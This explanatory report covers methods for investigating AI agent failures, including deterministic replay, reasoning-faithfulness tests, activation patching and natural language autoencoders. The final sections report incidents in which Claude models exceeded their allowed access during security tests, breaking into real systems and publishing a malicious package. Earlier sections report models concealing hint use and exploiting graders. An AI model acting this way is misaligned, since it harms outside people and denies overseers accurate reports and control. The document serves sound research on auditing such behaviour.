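Batch-invariant computation solves this by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method is slower because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's test took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

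LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In this mode, a developer can attach a seed to each request to fix the random draws, so the same input and seed give the same text even at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that it could also slow down other users' requests. When one request in a batch of 11 needed a reproducible answer, throughput for the whole batch fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

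Newer methods add much less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the batch the same shape instead of changing the arithmetic. Xin and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic but stop the software from choosing its method based on the batch.

| Method | Extra time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | 62% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, measured by LMSYS | 34% on average |
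| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, measured by Xin and colleagues | 67% to 930% |
| *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% |
| Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% |

The tests used different models and workloads, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but exact replay could be practical by late 2026 for an organisation that runs its own models. The organisation has to keep the same hardware setup and software version, because Xin and colleagues guarantee identical results only for a fixed deployment. It also has to turn the method on before the failure. If it does so afterwards, its replays will match one another, but the original decision may have depended on that day's traffic.

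### Copies that agree with each other

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a restored run behaves like the original when no language model is involved. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which tool calls can fail at random. A fixed script with access to the right answers replaced the agent and retried any failed call. The researchers saved a snapshot of the environment at 24 points, restored each one five times and compared hashes to confirm that the copies were identical. They did this at tool-call failure rates of 5% and 20%.

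| How the run was continued | Points that differed from the live run, 5% failures | Same, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executing the recorded steps with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restoring the snapshot with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restoring the snapshot and the random-number position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The five restored copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, including those where every copy was wrong. This happened because a seed fixes a long list of random numbers, which the program uses in order, and the snapshots did not include the live run's position in the list. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.71, 0.48, 0.91, 0.02, and a tool call fails when its number is below 0.05. The live run makes three calls before the snapshot.

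| | Next call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | 0.48, works | 0.91, works | 0.02, fails |
| Every restored copy | 0.62, works | 0.03, fails | 0.71, works |

All the copies restart from the top of the list, so comparing them with each other cannot reveal the mistake. An investigator has to compare a restored copy with the live run, or with a run that repeats the recorded steps from the beginning. Restoring the seed without the position was hardly better than using unrelated random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that unrelated numbers would have produced differences at about 45% and 84% of the points.

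The hashes caught all 45 single-field changes that the researchers made to test them, but they too couldn't detect a change in a field that the snapshot had never included. In a second environment, AppWorld, restoring a saved database file at first had no effect because the program kept using a copy in memory. No error message appeared, and the researchers found the problem only by checking the restored contents.

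The final outcome was the same in every comparison because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. A check that compared only outcomes would have reported perfect replay. A language model might not keep retrying. If a search for the refund policy fails, the agent may decide from memory instead, so a different pattern of tool failures could change the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often this happens.

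Placebo replays, which repeat the agent's original action, would not reveal the problem either. If the edited run and the placebo start from the same faulty copy, comparing them is fair, but it measures the edit's effect in a situation that may differ from the incident.

### A standard for blaming an agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp set three requirements for the experiment they want behind any claim of this kind:

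- **A frozen state.** The investigator restores both the environment, such as the shop's databases, and the state of the running programs, including the position in the random numbers.
- **One change to the history.** The same agent continues from that state with a history that differs only in the respect the explanation names.
- **A replay certificate.** The investigator reports how often restored runs agreed with a reference run when nobody edited the history, and sets the required level of agreement in advance.

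The change to the history can be any of the four kinds described earlier, such as correcting an error or inserting a fault.

None of the replay methods examined reports a certificate. Shah's program calculates an action-match rate, which is close to being a certificate, but the paper gives no figure for it. Min and colleagues had agents continue from 590 points at which the software had summarised their history, using either the new summary or a less compressed history. The shop would need this experiment to test its theory about the faulty summary. The researchers rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded steps. They checked that both versions used the same list of steps, but not that the resulting states were the same. The same steps can lead to different states if anything along the way is random.

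Freezing the environment also limits what the experiment can measure. Suppose the agent misread the delivery date and copied the wrong date into the customer's file. If the investigator corrects the date in the agent's history but leaves the file alone, the agent may read the wrong date again. The replay then measures only the effect of the agent's text. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the investigator would have to correct the file too or start the replay before the error. Damage to the environment can matter a lot. On a benchmark where coding agents fix a series of bugs, they fixed 58.9% of them when each bug came with a correct version of the earlier code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

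Records alone can be misleading where an experiment would not be. In the collection of 24,000 agent runs discussed earlier, the share of successful attacks that came through replies from outside services mostly reflected how often the benchmark's designers had put malicious instructions there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried counting only the runs in which they could find the point where the agent first read the malicious text. Among those runs, attacks through local files succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 58% for service replies. But they could find that point in 97% of runs with service replies and only 69% of runs with local files, so the difference may reflect which runs were counted. Because they had required at least 70% for each group, they reported no effect in either direction.

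Even with no attack present, agents failed 13.5% of the tasks that used service replies and 8.8% of those that used local files. To test whether the source of malicious text matters, a researcher could restore the same agent to the same state twice and give it the same text, once in a service reply and once in a file.

### One set of failures under three checks

How many runs count as faithfully replayed depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as a phone, email and a music service. The runs came from GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers made no new model calls, so any difference came from the environment.

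One procedure followed the declared settings and set the random seed once, at the start. A second procedure also reset the seed before every interaction. Each run had to pass twice.

| What had to match the original | Seed set once | Seed reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and final verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and final verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
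| Final verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap between the procedures shrinks from 26 runs to four and then to none. Most of the gap came from login tokens, the codes an app issues to show that a user has signed in. Their expiry times depend on random numbers, so the printed text differed even when nothing else did. In the four runs that still differed, the phone app's database held different information, including password-reset codes. The run missing from the last row was too slow to finish, so its outcome is unknown.

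The strict check excluded some kinds of run far more often than others. With the seed set once, only one of the 30 runs with at least two login requests passed, compared with all 41 of the others. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed. An investigator who studied only the runs that replayed exactly would learn mostly about short, simple failures.

The printed text may still matter, because a live agent reads it and may react to it. Liu and Lu repeated recorded code, which does the same thing whatever appears on the screen.

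Even the strict check can miss an important difference. One run with 20 logins passed it under both procedures, although each login produced a different token when the seed was set once and the same token when it was constantly reset. The run had printed only the first token, so its text was the same either way. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the first token to change a playlist. The change went through with the seed set once, but with constant resetting the app refused it because logging out had cancelled the only token.

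The example shows that a replay can match everything on record and still behave differently at the next step. It does not show how often such differences matter, because the researchers wrote that program and chose the run for being instructive. Resetting the seed matched more of the records, but nobody knows whether the original software handled its random numbers that way.

Checking can also create false differences. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after AppWorld's grading program had run, ten more runs appeared to fail under the second procedure because the grader had changed which database the export read from. Reading from the original database corrected all ten.

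### How much fidelity a claim needs

Liu and Lu recommend stating exactly what matched instead of calling a run replayable or not. For the mistaken refund, the requirements might look like this.

| Claim | What the replay has to reproduce |
|---|---|
| The recorded actions lead to a wrong refund | The final verdict |
| The recorded actions left the order marked as returned | The relevant database contents |
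| From this point, the current policy makes a refund less likely | The refund rate over many unedited continuations |
| With the same luck, the current policy would have prevented this refund | Every token and tool result of the original run |

The third claim requires what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call distributional replay, in which restored runs draw new random numbers but produce each outcome as often as live runs would. The last claim requires exact replay, in which an unedited continuation is bit-for-bit identical to the original.

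A shop deciding what to repair would learn more from the refund rate over many seeds than from a single replay with the original seed. If the shop keeps the seed and swaps in the current policy, it learns only whether the agent would have issued the refund under that seed. But if the current policy is a few words longer than the old one, the agent's later tokens may get different random draws. The refund might then disappear because of the document's length and not because of its 30-day limit.

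Exact replay is more useful as a check on the record. If the shop re-runs the unedited case and gets a different result, it knows that an input is missing.

Distributional replay is hard to certify because a refund incident happens only once, which leaves no live refund rate to compare with. The shop would have to certify its replay system on other runs, for example by restoring copies of test runs while the originals continue. Certification also takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate, for an experiment they have designed but not carried out, that it would take about 1,500 independent pairs of runs to show that two success rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. Their plan has 288 starting points, enough to detect differences of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points.

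### Models on somebody else's servers

A serious objection to the proposed standard is that most developers rent their models and cannot meet its strictest form. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four repeat answers they could compare matched the original. On their own server, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four comparisons are very few, the temperature was 1, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed, but the result fits with what is known about batching.

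Developers are also losing the settings that used to reduce variation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests that set a temperature and that DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude 5 Sonnet also ignores it, and Schmalbach, a software developer, reports the same of Gemini 3.6 Flash in a summary of Google's migration guide. Providers may also update a model without notice, so a later replay may test a different model from the one that failed.

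Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be impossible for hosted models, and their standard allows distributional evidence instead. Two practices make such evidence more reliable. *Belief-State Engine* compares methods using runs from the same day, so that a change at the provider is less likely to affect only one of them. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a connection error cut off one of 192 simulations. The replay used the same seeds but diverged from the part that had already finished, so the researchers used the whole new run, because joining its ending to the old beginning would have produced a record of a run that never happened.

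The shop can also learn from replaying the recorded context unedited on a hosted model. If the agent issues no refunds in 20 replays, the 95% interval for the refund rate runs from 0 to 16%, so the original refund may have been bad luck. With no refunds in 200 replays, the upper limit falls to about 2%, and a missing input becomes a more plausible explanation, such as reasoning that the provider withheld, a server fault or a change to the model since the incident. If most of the replays end in a refund, the recorded context is enough to produce the failure, and the shop can test which part of it is responsible.

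Providers could make exact replay available for the decisions that matter most. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, then recomputes short stretches in fixed-size batches and redoes anything that doesn't match. More than half of requests needed no corrections, and the extra work is proportional to the share of requests that ask for reproducible answers. A shop could request reproducible answers only when its agent is about to spend money.

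## Evidence from the model's reasoning and activations

An exact replay can reproduce the refund decision without explaining it. The decision itself produces two other kinds of evidence, the reasoning the model wrote before it acted and the network's activations, but a shop that rents its model usually has access to neither.

### Planting a hint

Suppose the refund agent's reasoning includes the sentence "The policy allows 60 days, so this order qualifies." This suggests that the outdated policy led to the decision, provided the sentence reflects how the model reached it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

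Researchers measure faithfulness by planting a known influence on a model's answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

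Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Two methods of scoring the reasoning gave quite different results.

| What the hint said | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and a panel of judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
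| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to the judges. A model that mentioned the professor but justified the answer on other grounds could therefore count as faithful under the second method but not the first. Under the first method, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

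DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of disclosure. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

Chance also affects these figures, because Young asked each question only once without a hint. If a model would pick the hinted answer on 2% of repeated questions without seeing the hint, and picks it on 20% when it sees the hint, then a tenth of the apparent influence is due to chance. The test counts those cases as failures to disclose the hint's influence, even though the hint had none.

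An investigator who has only the agent's final reply has much less evidence than one who can also read its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, looking for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. An investigator reading only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answer.

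### What a missing mention is worth

Disclosure rates affect how far an investigator should lower their suspicion of a cause that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden instruction in the customer's message caused the refund. The agent's reasoning says nothing about the instruction. Suppose also that a model that was not influenced by it would leave it out 90% of the time. If $d$ is the disclosure rate for real influences, Bayes' rule gives

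$$P(\text{instruction was the cause} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{1-d}{(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

| Disclosure rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability that the instruction was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's test | 45% |
| 54% | Hints about a professor's opinion, Young's test | 34% |
| 70% | All text hints, Young's test | 25% |
| 90% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Young's test | 10% |

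At the lowest rate, reading the reasoning barely changes what the investigator believes. None of these rates was measured on customer-service agents, and the shop's model could do better or worse.

How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The outdated policy would look helpful to the agent, so the agent might rely on it without mentioning it. A mention wouldn't prove that the policy influenced the decision, because the agent could cite the 60-day limit to justify a refund it was going to issue anyway.

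Reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring. Sisodia describes an OpenAI study in which monitors that read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's reasoning reflects what it does next well. But reasoning can predict an action well while leaving out part of what led to it.

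An investigator can also stop a recorded run partway through and ask the model about its situation. Anthropic did this when investigating four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The answers sometimes included information missing from the original reasoning, but they depended on how the question was worded. In the refund case, the model might answer "What is going on?" and "Did the customer's message tell you to ignore the policy?" with different accounts of the same decision.

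### Resampling one sentence

Researchers can change a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes, which avoids relying on the model's honesty. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks. When the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the reasoning text is a poor guide to how the model reached that answer.

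*Thought Anchors* (2025) examines which steps of a model's reasoning matter. One method is to resample a single sentence, much as an agent replay resamples a single action. The investigator cuts the reasoning off just before the sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and compares the results with continuations that keep the sentence.

Suppose the refund agent wrote "The order arrived 15 days ago". Of 100 continuations that keep this sentence, 90 end in a refund. Another 100 continuations start just before that sentence.

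| Next sentence | Continuations | Refunds | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, kept | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| A new one with the same mistake | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| A new one without the mistake | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The resampled runs end in a refund 58% of the time overall, so removing the original sentence appears to lower the refund rate by 32 percentage points. This understates the importance of the mistake, because the model usually made it again in other words. The refund rate is 80 points higher in runs with the mistake than in runs without it.

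Sorting the runs by their next sentence is a fair comparison because they all share the same text up to that point, and only the random draw determines which sentence comes next. Since nothing before the sentence differs between the runs, no hidden earlier cause can explain both the sentence and the refund. Sorting by a later sentence wouldn't rule this out, because the runs would already have diverged and something in between could have led to both.

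Even an effect of 80 points does not show why the model wrote the sentence. The cause might have been a misleading claim in the customer's message, and testing that means editing the message and resampling from an earlier point. Anthropic ran such experiments on its incident transcripts, but warns that edits and simulated tool results cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. A resampled model may also misbehave partly because the transcript contains earlier misbehaviour.

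### Information that the network holds but may not use

A model's activations include every influence on its output, even those its reasoning can leave out, because the network computes every output from them. However, activations are hard to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a newer tool, notes that even the outputs of the company's earlier tools for reading activations are complex.

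Researchers often use probes, which are small programs trained to predict a particular fact from activations. Sisodia describes probes from the University of California, Berkeley, that recover simple statements such as "Greg works as a nurse". During prompt injections, these statements were more faithful to the input than the model's replies. A similar probe might show that the refund agent's activations contained the correct delivery date even though the agent wrote the wrong one.

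A probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not have used it. Some probes succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The title refers to a similar result from a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

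The paper recommends running the same probe on a randomised copy of the network. If the probe does equally well on the random copy, its success on the original network is not evidence of anything the model learned.

### Swapping one activation

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a piece of information. For the refund, it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the policy in the context gives a 30-day limit.
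2. In the corrupted run, the context is identical except that the limit is 60 days.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the 60-day text again, but the software replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

Before choosing a token, the network gives each candidate a score called a logit. Let $D$ be the score for refusing minus the score for refunding. The share of the difference that the patch recovers is

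$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $D$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, then

$$R = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75.$$

Restoring this one activation undoes three quarters of the effect of changing the limit, so the activation probably carries information about the limit to the decision.

The figure depends on how the investigator measures the output. If refusing and refunding are the only options, the three scores correspond to refusal probabilities of about 95%, 27% and 88%, and the same patch recovers 89% of the difference in probability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sensitivity to experimental design among the known weaknesses of patching.

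The choice of the two texts also limits what patching can find. Both runs here contain the same customer message, so the experiment cannot locate the parts of the network that respond to it. An investigator who suspects a hidden instruction needs another pair of texts, one with the instruction and one without.

### Backup components and artificial states

A network may have several components that do the same job. Suppose components A and B both carry the policy limit to the decision. The agent might refuse only if both carry the 30-day limit, or it might refuse if either one does.

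| Patch | Refusal needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Put clean A into the corrupted run | Recovers 0% | Recovers 100% |
| Put corrupted A into the clean run | Loses 100% | Loses 0% |

An investigator who tries only one of these patches could wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases of the hydra effect, in which researchers disable a component and the behaviour persists because other pathways compensate. As with combined faults in an agent run, the remedy is to patch components in pairs as well as one at a time.

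Patching can also create a state that no ordinary text would produce. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, $(u, v)$. The value of $u$ encodes the policy limit, but no later part of the network uses it. The value of $v$ can make the model refuse, but it is zero in both the clean run, where the activation is $(1, 0)$, and the corrupted run, where it is $(-1, 0)$. The two runs have different outcomes because of another part of the network.

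Some methods swap only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If the investigator chooses the diagonal $(1, 1)$, that part is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the clean run and $(-0.5, -0.5)$ in the corrupted run. The patched activation is therefore

$$(-1, 0) - (-0.5, -0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, which neither original run produced, and the model refuses. The investigator might wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to pass on the policy limit, when the patch has switched on a dormant pathway. Comparing the patched activation with those from ordinary runs could reveal the mistake.

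### Attribution graphs

Patching many places one at a time is slow, and it does not directly show how they connect. An attribution graph is an attempt to map the route from a prompt to one particular output. To build one, researchers substitute a more readable replacement model for parts of the network. It describes activations as sums of features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept such as "refund" or "ends in 91":

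$$h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_k f_k + e.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $f_i$ is a feature, $a_i$ is how active that feature is, and $e$ is the error, the part of the activation that the features miss. Adding the error back makes the replacement match the original network on this prompt. The researchers then estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the larger contributions as arrows.

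Suppose the total push towards a refund is 4.0, and the graph attributes 1.8 to a "60 days" feature, 1.0 to a "dissatisfied customer" feature and 1.2 to error terms. The error terms leave 30% of the push unexplained. If the hidden instruction worked through them, the graph might have no arrow from the customer's message to show it.

The arrows in the graph describe the replacement model and may rest on estimates of the effects of tiny changes. Completely removing a feature from the original network can have a different effect, especially if another part of the network can take over its role. An investigator therefore has to suppress or strengthen the feature in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

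*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case that a trace could not explain. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model was reading the question, and it influenced the reply more than an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. This suggests that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Weakening the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reported 492 would test that explanation directly.

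### Activations described in words

The researchers first got the idea that Opus 4.6 had calculated the answer in advance from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. This consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as

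$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often confabulate, for example by naming a historical source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other named things and 24% of its claims about details. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's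 thoughts in the same way.

An experiment in the same article on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, shows that a good reconstruction score is not enough to establish that an NLA's description is true. NLA training normally begins with examples in which Claude summarises what a model might be processing at some point in a text. The experimenters instead asked Claude for false statements. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as a normally trained one, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed for reconstruction. The normally trained NLA made plausible claims more often, but they were still only 7.6% of its total, far fewer than for the Opus 4.6 NLA, so the exact figures may not apply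 to larger models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also test descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, an NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. A successful edit is better evidence than the description alone because it alters the model's behaviour.

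NLAs can also suggest where to look for a cause in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had inferred early on that the user's native language was Russian, sometimes before the message gave any reasonable clue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The training data thus independently supported the hypothesis suggested by the activations, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible description or a suspicious training example alone. A provider could investigate a model's tendency to please customers in the same way, but a shop that rents the model could not.

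In another test, the researchers had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit the preferences of the program that graded its answers. With an NLA, the agent could identify this root cause without access to the training data. Access to more data sometimes made its investigation worse. An agent that could search all the training data tended to look only at the later stages of training, and did worse than one that could search only the first stage, which contained the relevant documents.

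Running an NLA on a whole incident would take a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one activation per token of a 30,000-token context would require about 15 million tokens. Investigators have to choose which parts to read, and can miss a cause that lies elsewhere.

### Many circuits, one behaviour

Many explanations can fit even a perfect record of a small network's activations. In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests identify only one circuit and one explanation of what it computes.

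They trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. For each one, they removed the rest of the network and tested whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. On average, each was compatible with about 536 interpretations of what its neurons computed, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

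They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. A formula passes this test if changing one of its steps has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. The researchers tried two formulas, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match them to the network.

The 85 circuits share six hidden neurons, so they must overlap heavily and are not 85 separate mechanisms. But overlap cannot explain why two different formulas both passed the intervention test. When the hidden layers were increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not reliably leave only one.

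Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be different there, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. Other research gives reasons to doubt that it does. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and finds that evidence from circuits does not hold up across them. It warns particularly about explanations that organisations file with regulators, where a single circuit could look more certain than it is.

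Some explanations may seem to conflict only because they differ in their level of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a model has one natural set of parts. The same method can find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on the researchers' settings. For example, "refund rules" and "a 60-day refund limit" could both accurately describe what influenced the agent. The two XOR formulas are harder to reconcile because they describe different intermediate steps.

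### Repair without a unique explanation

A common reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't the only one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, under which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. They cite a dispute over patches that activate dormant pathways, in which defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and change the model's behaviour.

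Investigators don't need to choose between competing explanations that lead to the same repair. Suppose one proposed circuit passes the policy limit through component A and another passes it through component B. Both imply that correcting the document would prevent the refund, so the shop can update its index without knowing which is right. The choice matters if the provider wants to alter the model. Suppressing A might work if the first explanation is right and do nothing if the second is. If A and B can each substitute for the other, the provider would have to change both.

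*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an example in machine translation, where a mechanism might respond to gender directly or use profession as a stand-in. Both explanations can be reproduced, so the paper recommends testing them on unfamiliar inputs for which they predict different results. Investigators of the refund could do the same with messages that contain commands but no emotional appeal, and vice versa. The results would help distinguish a response to instructions from a general eagerness to please.

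Successful predictions don't show that an explanation is unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes moving from "a circuit that produces this behaviour" to "the circuit that causes it" as a common error in interpretability. An incident report can avoid this error by stating which intervention changed the outcome, how often, and which other explanations predict the same result.

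Full access to a model's activations gives researchers data they would otherwise lack, but they still can't fully interpret it, and storing more activations would not solve this. Anthropic has this access to its own models but still trusts their written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting this kind of evidence. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability tools, whose results are sensitive to how researchers set them up, and it describes its interpretability evidence about Claude Mythos 5 as only weakly suggestive.

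## How two incident investigations looked for causes

In 2026, two organisations used many of these methods to investigate AI agents that had attacked real people and companies during security tests. Anthropic examined incidents in its own tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined one in its tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Both could read the model's full reasoning and re-run the model from chosen points, so they had far better evidence than a shop that rents its model.

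### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during three of these exercises. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning.

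In September, Anthropic withdrew that inference. It now considered the reasoning biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The July explanation was that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation and that this belief led them to attack. Reasoning text is evidence that the models held this belief only if the text is faithful. It cannot establish that the belief caused the attack, because a model could write the same sentences while attacking for another reason.

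The July search had also missed an incident. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, but left out other transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found the missed incident, the fourth, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

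The incident that worried Anthropic most was a run of 1,881 actions by Mythos 5. At action 30, the model reached the real internet with credentials it had found in the exercise. It also read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Around action 67, it committed to publishing malicious code under that name. It succeeded around action 1,400, and 15 outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

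### Changing the evidence in front of the model

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably real. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

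The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, and something in the context changed its reading. But the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer a question that the model in the run didn't have to address. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction about having no internet access, which gave the model in the run a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

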